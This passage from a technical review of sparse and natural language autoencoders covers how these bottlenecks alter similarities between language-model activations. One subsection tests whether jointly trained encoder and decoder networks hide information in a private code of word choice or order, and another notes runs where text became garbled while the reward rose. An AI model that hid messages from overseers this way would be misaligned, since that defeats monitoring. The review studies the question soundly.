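In a longer version of the paper, published in 2016, Gupta and colleagues repeated the search with the same Bible text in four more languages. The critical size was 40 for Russian, 45 for Spanish, 50 for Turkish and 70 for Arabic. Across the five languages, a very small sample, it rose with perplexity, a measure of how hard the next word is to predict. The correlation was 0.96 for whole words and 0.89 for stems. Gupta and colleagues report p-values of 0.10 and 0.04 and call only the second correlation significant, but with five languages in both cases, the higher correlation must have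 the lower p-value. The first p-value should be about 0.01, so 0.10 is probably a decimal-point error.

The critical size of 40 depends on these networks and this text, so it can't be used to decide how wide a code for language-model activations should be. It is also only the width at which results for the *average* pair start to get worse. Sentences that differ in a single word could have merged at a much larger width without noticeably changing the curve.

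### Similarity from layer to layer

Durbha, Goerttler and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Analysis of Learned Representations in Encoder-Decoder Architectures*, trained ten copies of an autoencoder on handwritten digits, each from different random starting weights. At every layer of each copy, they measured how dissimilar the activations were for each pair of images, then correlated these dissimilarities across copies. The correlation fell through the encoder, was lowest at the bottleneck and rose again through the decoder. The copies therefore arranged the images differently in their codes but produced similar reconstructions, which is another reason to compute pair similarities from reconstructions rather than codes.

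Durbha and colleagues also compared layers within a single network. Layers resembled their neighbours more than their mirror images, even though mirrored layers, such as the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer, have the same width. Comparing mirrored hidden layers is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the input with the output.

In *How do Variational Autoencoders Learn?*, Bonheme and Grzes (2022) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare layers in 300 variational autoencoders trained on images. The encoder in these models outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the code is drawn at random from that distribution. A penalty limits how much information the code can carry. When they strengthened the penalty, the early encoder layers hardly changed, but the code and the decoder layers changed a great deal. This suggests that a tighter bottleneck damages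 the representation at the code, not in the layers before it. They warn, though, that CKA can miss differences outside the directions of highest variance, and small details may well lie there.

In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), Sun, Wu and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after study of an SAE's geometry. They took activations for three concepts (months, weekdays and chemical elements) from three language models, sorted them into clusters, and estimated each cluster's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to locate a point in it. They then did the same for the SAE's codes. The average dimension was higher for the codes in eight of the nine combinations of model and concept. For months in GPT-2, for example, it rose from 3.01 to 3.25.

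This comparison doesn't establish that SAEs add distinctions, because it covers only the codes, and the decoder could still map different codes to nearly the same reconstruction. Sun and colleagues also compressed both sets of vectors to 50 dimensions with a non-linear method before measuring them, so their results can't be converted into changes in cosine.

### Missing features and shrunken coefficients

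No published study appears to have compared the cosines of pairs of activations before and after an SAE, but we can calculate how the two best-known faults of SAEs would affect those cosines. One fault is that the dictionary lacks a feature, a direction that represents some property of the input. The other is that the coefficients, the numbers that multiply the decoder's directions, are too small.

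When a dictionary lacks a feature, inputs that differ only in that feature get the same reconstruction. In the earlier model, each activation has a common part with squared length 0.40, a topic with 0.36 and a detail with 0.24. If the dictionary has an entry for Oslo but none for Bergen or Tromsø, sentences about ferries to Bergen and to Tromsø have identical reconstructions. The reconstructions for ferries to Oslo and to Bergen still differ, but their centred similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because the Bergen reconstruction, once centred, contains only the topic. The centred similarity between a ferry to Bergen and a museum in Bergen falls to zero, while the similarity between a ferry to Oslo and a museum in Oslo doesn't change.

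A narrow linear bottleneck loses the same directions for every input, but an SAE can lose information about one city and keep it for another. If an SAE lost Bergen and kept Oslo, a test that used only Oslo would not detect the fault. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) would barely change either. If one input in 10,000 mentions Bergen, losing the city lowers the FVE by 0.00004.

Rare features are the most likely to be missing. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which the frequency of cities, foods, animals and chemical elements predicted whether an SAE had learned them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 entries. The larger one had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller one. The smaller SAE's reconstructions were worse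 on inputs where those entries were active, as expected if it lacked the features.

If an SAE makes every coefficient too small, its reconstructions move towards the bias, the fixed offset that the decoder adds. Suppose the bias equals the mean activation and the SAE's only error is to multiply every coefficient by 0.8. Each reconstruction's deviation from the mean is then 20 per cent too short, so the unexplained fraction of variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the FVE is 0.96. Dividing these deviations by 0.8 would recover every activation exactly, so the SAE has lost no information.

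The raw similarities still rise. The squared length of each reconstruction is 0.40 + 0.8² × 0.60 = 0.784. The average dot product of unrelated pairs stays at 0.40, so their average cosine rises to 0.40/0.784 = 0.51. An ideal decoder with an FVE of 0.96 would have raised it only to 0.41.

| Pair, raw cosine | Before | All details missing | All coefficients × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
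| Same topic, different detail | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Same detail, different topic | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The unrelated pairs look almost the same in both cases, but the last row differs. Losing details makes inputs that shared a lost detail less similar, whereas shrinkage makes every pair more similar. Centring completely removes the effect of this shrinkage.

How shrinking the coefficients affects cosine similarity depends on the position of the bias. If the bias were zero and the coefficients also had to supply the part common to all the activations, multiplying every coefficient by 0.8 would shorten each reconstruction without changing its direction, so the cosines between reconstructions would stay the same.

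Real shrinkage is less even than this. Older SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. For a single feature with true strength a and coefficient z, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so it takes a larger share of weak features than of strong ones and removes the weakest altogether. In the example, the topic has length 0.60 and the detail 0.49. Subtracting 0.30 from both leaves 0.30 and 0.19. The centred similarity of two sentences with the same topic then rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and that of two sentences with the same detail falls from 0.40 to 0.29. Losing the detail would produce the same pattern, but here a probe can still read it.

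Many newer SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping a fixed number of entries or by using a learned threshold. Engels and colleagues say that these designs cause less shrinkage, but they still found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. Short reconstructions don't prove that the coefficients have shrunk, because an ideal decoder's outputs are short too. With a common part of 0.40 and an FVE of 0.68, they would also be 10 per cent shorter than the activations.

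A regression can distinguish the two. After both sets are centred, it finds the single scale factor for all the reconstructions that makes them best fit the activations. This factor is 1 for an ideal decoder and 1/0.8 = 1.25 when the coefficients are 20 per cent too small.

### SAE errors against random errors

The best-known substitution result made SAE errors look surprisingly harmful. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced the activations of GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, over two million tokens. Gurnee compared these with random errors, made by moving each activation as far as the SAE had moved it but in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio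 was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Errors building up over many positions could have caused the gap, so Gurnee also replaced the activation of one token at a time. The reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random error at that token. The damage was uneven, with many reconstructions no worse than random errors and many others far worse.

Gurnee tested one form of shrinkage by rescaling each original activation to the length of its reconstruction. This had almost no effect on the predictions, so the harm must come from errors in direction. But rescaling a vector doesn't change its cosine with other vectors, so this test doesn't rule out shrinkage towards the bias, which does change directions.

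Random errors may affect the model too little to be a fair comparison for SAE errors. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers. If the differences between real activations lay within 77 directions, only about a tenth of a random error's squared length would lie in those directions, and the rest might not affect the model's output. An SAE's errors would lie mostly within the 77 directions. Even an ideal decoder would then fail Gurnee's test, because replacing Oslo with an average over cities produces an error that points towards other real activations.

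Later experiments support this explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies that used the difference between two real activations instead of the random direction. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations gradually towards either another real activation or that activation's SAE reconstruction. In both cases, the model's output stayed stable for a while and then changed abruptly, only slightly later for reconstructions.

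So SAE errors probably aren't strange in themselves. But the worst errors for pair similarity are those that point from one real activation towards another, because they can bring two inputs' activations closer together, while random errors of the same size would barely change the difference between them.

Engels and colleagues studied the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, then tested it on new activations. The map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that there are whole groups of directions that the SAEs mostly fail to learn. Shrinkage wasn't the main reason the errors were predictable. A map that only undid shrinkage would give predictions nearly parallel to the activations, but the cosine between the fitted map's predictions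 and the activations was about 0.5.

An SAE's error can be predictable from the original activation without being recoverable from the reconstruction. In PCA, for example, the error is an exact linear function of the activation, but nothing in the reconstruction reveals what PCA dropped. For pairs of activations, a predictable error means that the SAE repeatedly weakens the same kinds of difference, so a well-chosen set of minimal pairs should be able to identify them.

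Making the SAE larger reduced only part of the error. When the dictionary grew but the number of active entries was fixed, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same in the middle layers of the Gemma models. Large and small SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens. A better method of choosing the active entries for an existing dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent. Both parts of the error matter, since adding either one back to the reconstructions improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

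### One dominant direction can hide the loss

The FVE of an SAE can be close to 1 even when the SAE reconstructs ordinary differences badly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models. In the middle layers of these models, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction, because a few tokens have enormous values there. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score whatever it does with the rest. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

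unexplained fraction outside the direction ≈ overall unexplained fraction ÷ (1 − w).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. With an ideal decoder, squared distances between activations would therefore shrink by 0.04 per cent on average overall, but by 33 per cent outside the dominant direction, where most ordinary tokens differ from each other.

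The problem varies between models and between collections of SAEs. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Among public SAEs, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically 99 times the overall unexplained fraction for Qwen Scope, about twice for Gemma Scope 2, and nearly equal for the original Gemma Scope. For Qwen Scope, removing the 0.8 per cent of activations with extreme lengths brought the two fractions within about 3 per cent of each other. Its developers had excluded such activations from training, so the high ratio comes mainly from inputs the SAEs weren't built for.

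The dominant direction can also take up most of the code's active entries. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs allow 64 active entries. In the three models where they counted, about 63 of these helped to rebuild the dominant direction on tokens with enormous values. That left almost nothing to describe what the token was about, so two such tokens could easily come out alike.

To remedy this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before encoding and add it back, unchanged, after decoding. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. When they put the reconstructions back into the models, the new design damaged predictions up to 44 per cent less than the standard one. The new design has a small advantage because it uses an extra number for the dominant direction. When they removed one of the 64 entries to compensate,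 most of the gain in reconstruction remained.

Another remedy is to rescale the activations before training so that they vary about equally in all directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39 per cent, slightly more than the first remedy did, but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE. That might be acceptable to a researcher who cares about small differences between inputs, but probably not to one who wants to put the reconstructions back into the model.

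Another recent design changes how the encoder picks its entries. A standard encoder scores each entry by a dot product, which grows with the length of the activation. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that when all the tokens in a batch share a limited number of active entries, long activations get a disproportionate number of them, whatever their content. Short activations get fewer, and presumably lose more detail. The paper replaces the dot product with a blend of cosine and length. It reports that in tests on Qwen3-8B, reconstruction did not improve, but the accuracy of classifiers reading a single code entry rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The properties became easier to find in the code, which doesn't mean that more of them reached the reconstruction.

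The readability of a code is not a reliable guide to the quality of its reconstructions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) used vectors that describe satellite images to compare ordinary SAEs with one whose dictionary consisted of fixed random directions. The entries of both kinds responded to far fewer types of land cover than the numbers in the original vectors did, which is usually taken as a sign of a clear code. But on one of the two datasets, the random dictionary left eight times as much variance unexplained as the ordinary SAEs did.

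### What SAE studies measure instead of pairs

Good predictions don't guarantee preserved similarities either. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Their reconstructions had much lower match similarity than those of ordinary SAEs that harmed predictions about as much, although the output-trained SAEs also used fewer active entries. The two kinds would have scored about the same on a substitution test, but their tables of pair similarities could be very different.

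Cosines appear often in SAE research, but usually between dictionary directions. Delisle and Tan, for example, count a feature as shared by two SAEs if their dictionaries contain directions with a cosine of at least 0.7. This measures whether training finds the same features twice. Two SAEs could share few features and still produce the same reconstructions, so these cosines can't be used to measure the similarity of inputs.

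*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) uses squared error and match similarity to evaluate how well a sparse code preserves the geometry of vectors that represent places on Earth. Neither measure shows whether vectors that were far apart have moved closer together.

Deshpande's probe-preserving SAEs come closer to a test of pairwise similarity, because ridge probes are linked to pairwise dot products. The lower probe disagreement is indirect evidence that an SAE can better preserve relations between inputs at nearly the same reconstruction error. But probe disagreement is one number for all pairs, so it can't show whether related inputs moved closer together or farther apart.

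Search systems provide a more practical test, because many rank passages by the similarity between each passage's vector and the query's. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) replaced such vectors with reconstructions from an SAE with 128 active entries and found that this largely preserved search results on a standard collection of web queries. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses the same kind of test for SAEs with 32 to 128 active entries. If the right passages still rank first, the similarities that decide the ranking have mostly kept their order. But this test, like nearest-match retrieval, reveals little about lost details unless the collection contains passages that differ only in those details.

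## How well activations survive a passage through text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation with a few dozen numbers, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a few paragraphs of English. The best NLAs still recover well over half of the variance. Their effect on the similarity between pairs of activations is harder to establish, because published tests mostly compare each reconstruction with its own original. As before, numbers without a named source are calculations or invented examples.

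### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of an NLA from copies of the language model under study. The encoder, which they call the verbalizer, is a complete copy. Its input is a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains one placeholder token. A language model normally converts every token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. At the placeholder, the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text, drawing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.

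The decoder, or reconstructor, is a second copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned affine map then converts the decoder's activation at the last token of that prompt into the reconstruction.

Before training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1. The description therefore doesn't have to convey length, and two activations that differ only in length count as the same vector. They rescale a reconstruction to the length of the activation it replaces before putting it back into the model.

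### Training on summaries, then on reconstruction error

Untrained copies of the model make a poor NLA because the verbalizer has never been given a late-layer activation as an embedding, and it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with supervised examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude worked from the text alone, so imitating a summary of the text recovers about a third of the variance.

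The second stage is reinforcement learning. Gradients can't pass backwards through randomly drawn words, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training makes the descriptions with the smallest squared errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor continues to train on the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it had after the supervised stage.

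Training includes the penalty and the supervised start because the reward doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The content of the starting examples matters less for reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports nearly the same accuracy for an NLA that started from entirely implausible statements.

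Because all the vectors have length 1, reducing the squared error raises the match similarity. Denamganaï points out that the objective never compares one activation with another. It therefore discourages an NLA from merging two inputs only indirectly, because merging them makes at least one of the reconstructions worse.

### How much variance comes back

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would add about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. For Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

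Other figures fall in the same range. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists 0.752 for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on its training distribution, a mixture of chats and web text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and reached about 0.75.

Small differences between such scores may come from the formula used. The model card *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* warns that a different baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points. For example, suppose the mean similarity of unrelated activations, m, is 0.40 and the NLA's squared error is 0.30. A baseline that always returns the mean activation has an error of 0.60, so the FVE is 0.50. If the baseline must also return a vector of length 1, its error is 2 − 2√0.40 ≈ 0.74, and the same NLA's FVE is 0.59.

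An NLA can lose variance because the description is poor or because the reconstructor uses it poorly. *nla-phi4-universal-ar-v2*, the card for a home-made NLA for Microsoft's Phi-4, tries to separate these causes. On 50 new texts, reference descriptions gave a match similarity of 0.676, and the verbalizer's descriptions gave 0.587. The card treats 0.676 as the ceiling and attributes the gap to the verbalizer. But 0.676 isn't a true ceiling, because a verbalizer can do better than its reference descriptions, as the gains from reinforcement learning in the original NLAs show.

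A higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more informative description either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of what could be learned from its text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B, and results on all their evaluations improved over the first 100 training rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more.

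The verbalizer in their improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24 activation. A difference between two reconstructions would then not show that the layer-24 activations contained that difference, because it could have come from the verbalizer's other inputs. The same problem arises with an encoder that also receives the prompt.

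### Rewording, translating and shuffling the description

Two networks that train together could develop a private code, in which the choice of synonyms or the order of bullet points carries information unrelated to the text's meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Most of the information must therefore be in the text's meaning.

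Two other changes, rewriting the description to make it coherent and cutting it to two or three sentences, did much more harm. Both remove content (the coherent rewrite drops contradictory claims), so a large loss is expected even without a private code.

Denamganaï ran a harsher test on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by shuffling all the words of a description. This moved the reconstruction by 15 per cent of the angle between it and another conversation's reconstruction, compared with a median of 2 per cent for paraphrases. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the two networks share concerns word order. But ordinary English also loses meaning when its words are scrambled, so a private convention isn't needed to explain the result. The paraphrase results are more worrying, because 5 per cent of paraphrases moved the reconstruction by over 25 per cent of that angle, although a language model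 had judged their meaning unchanged.

If two inputs get descriptions with the same meaning, their reconstructions will usually be almost identical, however different the activations were. Small differences in the text also have small effects. In Denamganaï's experiment, replacing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.9996 between the two versions), while the typical reconstruction was 22 degrees from its own activation. According to a curve fitted to the results, moving the reconstruction that far would take about 62 token replacements.

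### Finding one activation among a thousand

Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. It describes activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B in at most 128 tokens. The match similarity is only about 0.8, yet when Chalnev compared each reconstruction with 1,000 original activations, the closest was the correct one 95.7 per cent of the time.

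The two figures seem to conflict, but identifying an item in a list takes little information. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the list, so ten answers are enough to separate 1,024 items. Picking one of 1,000 therefore takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Allowing for mistakes, a test with hit rate p and chance rate q shows that the reconstruction carries at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits

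about which item it came from. For Chalnev's test, this is 9.3 bits. A string of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 2,100.

The formula also makes it easier to compare tests with different pool sizes. Denamganaï's reconstructions identified the right activation out of 40 in 95 per cent of cases. This is almost the same hit rate as Chalnev's, but with a pool of 40 it guarantees only 4.8 bits.

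A geometric calculation gives the same answer. With m at 0.40 and an ideal decoder, a match similarity of 0.8 goes with an average cosine of 0.5 between reconstructions and unrelated activations, as calculated earlier. The right activation therefore ranks first unless one of the other 999 exceeds that average by at least 0.3. If their cosines were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.077, the right activation would rank first about 95.7 per cent of the time.

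Reconstructions can be almost parallel and still be matched to the right activations. Suppose a decoder returns the mean activation plus one tenth of each activation's deviation from it. If m, the average cosine between unrelated activations, is 0.40 and the deviations are equally long, the match similarity is 0.72 and the average cosine between unrelated reconstructions is 0.985. Each reconstruction is still closest to its own activation, so retrieval is perfect.

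Successful retrieval is also weak evidence that any particular property survived. Chalnev had a language model answer questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the activations. For sentiment, accuracy was 72.5 per cent from the descriptions and 88.5 per cent with the probes. For identifying the language of a text, the figures were 50.7 and 99.5 per cent, with 50 per cent expected by chance. After training on multilingual text, language identification from the descriptions rose to 78.5 per cent. Chalnev didn't probe the reconstructions, so they might have kept some information that the language model couldn't find in the descriptions.

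Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, so successful retrieval doesn't establish that the description is correct.

### One NLA on 28 layers

The Qwen2.5-7B reproduction mentioned earlier, a 2026 blog post, tested how well an NLA trained on layer 20 works at other layers, using 2,000 texts and two baselines. In the first, the verbalizer described a vector of random noise, which shows how well a description unconnected to any text does. In the second, the reconstructor received the description of a different text. This baseline is stricter because a description of any real activation may capture features that all activations at that layer share.

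The NLA beat the noise baseline at every layer, including the three where it didn't clearly beat mismatched descriptions. From layer 10 to layer 25, its match similarity stayed above 0.50 and its FVE above zero, and results were best at layer 20. At these layers, the right activation was among the ten closest of 500 in 40 per cent of cases. That guarantees only about 1.3 bits of information, much less than Chalnev's test guarantees.

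Rescaling activations from other layers to the typical length at layer 20 made almost no difference, so differences in length don't explain the decline away from layer 20. Part of the decline may come from the reconstructor, which learned to produce layer-20 vectors. Even given a perfect description of a layer-12 activation, it could return the layer-20 vector for the same text. Fitting an affine map from these reconstructions to layer-12 activations, as in the earlier test, would show how much information the descriptions kept.

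The post also includes a table of cosines between reconstructions, where each entry compares two layers on the same texts. A high value for layers 19 and 21 means that the verbalizer's descriptions of a text lead to similar vectors at both layers. The table doesn't show whether the vectors for two different texts have become more alike.

### What can be inferred about pairs

A search of papers and posts from May 2026 onward found no study that measured the similarity between different inputs before and after a text bottleneck. The closest measurements are Denamganaï's angles between activations and their reconstructions. A conversation's reconstruction was about 22 degrees from its activation, and replacing its description with another conversation's added 23.86 degrees. The cosine is therefore about 0.93 with the conversation's own description and 0.70 with another's.

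The mismatched value, 0.70, is the average cosine between activations and unrelated reconstructions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the square root of (average pair similarity before encoding × average pair similarity after). The product of those two averages must therefore be at least 0.70², or 0.49, for any decoder. With an ideal decoder, the average pair similarity would be 0.70 × 0.93 = 0.65 before encoding and 0.65/0.93² = 0.75 after. Denamganaï took every activation from the same position near the end of a conversation, which may explain why unrelated inputs would start out so similar.

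Lek and colleagues also tested closely related inputs, but compared their descriptions instead of their reconstructions. They built 658 pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model then answered a question about one text, such as who lent the book, using the description of either that text or its partner. After the supervised stage, the right description made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the partner's description did. This ratio rose to between 3 and 11 within a few hundred training steps. Training therefore made the descriptions of similar inputs differ more, at least on the questions asked.

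The reconstructions may not reflect all of that increase. A detail in a description can rule out some activations without changing the average of the rest, as in the earlier example of a code that recorded only whether two facts matched. Lek and colleagues prove that such a detail can't improve the best possible reconstruction score, which for vectors of length 1 depends only on the length of that average. Two different descriptions can therefore have the same ideal reconstruction.

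For Chalnev's match similarity of 0.8, the earlier m/c² rule predicts the average similarity of unrelated pairs after the round trip. The table is calculated for an ideal decoder and includes the FVE of reconstructions scaled to length 1.

| Mean pair similarity before | Mean pair similarity after | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

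If m were 0.40, the similarity of unrelated pairs would rise to about 0.63 on average, and the autoencoder would be about as accurate as the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues after their supervised start. If m were 0, a match similarity of 0.8 would put the autoencoder within the final range of those NLAs, and unrelated pairs wouldn't become more similar. The prediction therefore depends heavily on m, which can't be determined from a match similarity. The reconstructor described in the card *nla-qwen3-4b-universal-ar* reaches raw match similarities of 0.96 to 0.99 in the first ten layers, but the card warns that each layer's mean activation dominates these values and recommends comparing centred cosines.

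The decoder's training can also break the rule. The reconstructors for Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 are also trained with a contrastive objective, which rewards a reconstruction for being closer to its original activation than to other activations. This pushes the decoder toward exaggerating differences between inputs, so its reconstructions could be less similar to each other than those of an ideal decoder.

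### Random wording can hide the rise

Random variation between descriptions lowers pair similarities. It offsets more of the expected rise when the reconstructor relies more on details that vary from one description to the next.

In the earlier ferry example, each activation is made up of a common part, a topic part and a city part, with squared lengths 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. Suppose the verbalizer always gets the topic right but names the right city only half the time, and otherwise picks one at random from a long list. An ideal decoder adds the named city's part at half strength, because the name is right half the time. A poorer decoder might add it at full strength. The table compares both decoders with a bottleneck that leaves the city out.

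| Raw cosine | Before | City left out | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated inputs | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Same topic, different cities | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Same activation, two descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Activation and its reconstruction | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Half of the descriptions name the wrong city, but with the city at full strength, the first two rows look as if the bottleneck had no effect. The third row shows that two descriptions of the same ferry give reconstructions with an average cosine of only 0.82, so much of the apparent difference between ferries is random. An NLA's reconstructor probably falls between the two decoders, because it trains on the verbalizer's descriptions, including their mistakes, and can learn to give unreliable details less weight.

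Lek and colleagues have also developed a decoder, Flow-NLA, that can produce random differences by itself. It learns the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess, so it can behave like the earlier decoder that picked a city at random. They compared the spread of its samples with that of real activations outside the 64 directions of greatest variance. Under an earlier training objective, the spread of the samples shrank as their average became more accurate. Under the final objective, it approached the spread of the real activations. Average distances between samples could then look normal even if the text had lost much detail.

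Averaging several reconstructions of the same activation removes most of this randomness. In the full-strength example, the wrong cities would cancel out over many descriptions, and the similarity of two ferries to different cities would rise from 0.76 to 0.93. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions to change a model's behaviour, they averaged the resulting vectors over five sampled descriptions.

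## Which distinctions a text bottleneck drops

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few paragraphs of text, which can't mention everything that separates one input from another. Most tests suggest that these descriptions preserve an input's general subject much better than its names, numbers and events. Researchers edited the descriptions, checked their claims or trained probes rather than comparing pairs of inputs, so we have to infer what the results predict for pairs. Numbers without a named source are calculations or invented examples.

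The reconstructed activation may not distinguish a nine o'clock ferry from a ten o'clock ferry, for one of three reasons. The original activation may never have represented the hour, in which case the autoencoder did not lose it. Otherwise, the encoder may have left the hour out of the text, or the decoder may not have used it.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto audited the public NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B on web text similar to the NLA's training data. Language models picked out 1,517 specific claims in the NLA's descriptions and rewrote each description with one claim changed to a false alternative. The decoder then produced one vector from the original description and one from the edited description. If the edited description's vector was clearly less similar to the activation than the original's, the reconstruction had depended on the changed claim.

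The unedited descriptions averaged 0.84 on the earlier scale, where a mismatched reconstruction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Very few of the claims affected the score.

| Drop in score required | Share of claims that caused it | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2 to 5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5 to 2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0 to 2.2% |

Edits that should have had no effect rarely changed the score by more than 0.017, so even the lowest threshold is above the noise.

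Larger changes to the text show what the decoder uses. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, and masking words such as "the" and "of" lowered it to 0.72. Masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. The decoder therefore needs the content words as a group but hardly depends on any one specific claim. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the input. Redundancy may also reduce the effect of changing a single claim. If a description mentions fjords, a harbour and Norwegian timetables, changing "Oslo" to "Bergen" leaves most of the clues in place.

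Dingeto treats the figure of about 2 per cent as a lower bound because reconstruction is an insensitive test. In one control, where the activation was known to contain a certain topic, adding candidate topics to the description and ranking the results by score identified the right topic only 28 per cent of the time.

Whether the audit detects a fact also depends on the fact's size, measured as its share q of the activation's squared length after centring. If an ideal decoder reconstructs the fact in full, replacing it with a wrong one lowers a score of 0.84 by q/0.84. In the earlier ferry example, q was 0.10 for each fact, so the drop would be 0.12 and the audit would detect it. For a fact with q below 0.04, the drop would be smaller than the 0.05 threshold even with perfect reconstruction. Two activations that differed only in such a fact would have a centred similarity above 0.96 before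 reconstruction.

Many of the claims were probably false before the edits. Replacing one wrong city with another shouldn't make a reconstruction worse, so a low share partly reflects how rarely the NLA gets specifics right.

Comparing a pair depends on how similar the two reconstructions are to each other, which the audit doesn't report. At a score of 0.84, each reconstruction is about 33 degrees from the centred activation, so two equally good ones could be up to 66 degrees apart, on opposite sides of it. Such a large gap is unlikely, because the single-token edits described earlier moved the same NLA's reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees on average. Two ferry descriptions that differ only in the hour should therefore produce almost identical reconstructions.

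Denamganaï offers an explanation for this. Descriptions that differ in one claim are nearly the same string, and a decoder that responds smoothly to its input turns them into nearly the same vector, whether or not the changed claim is true. Descriptions of unrelated activations differ in many places at once, so their vectors end up far apart. An unproved conjecture in the paper limits how often a true description can beat a false rival:

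success rate ≤ 1/2 + CLw/(σ√(2π)).

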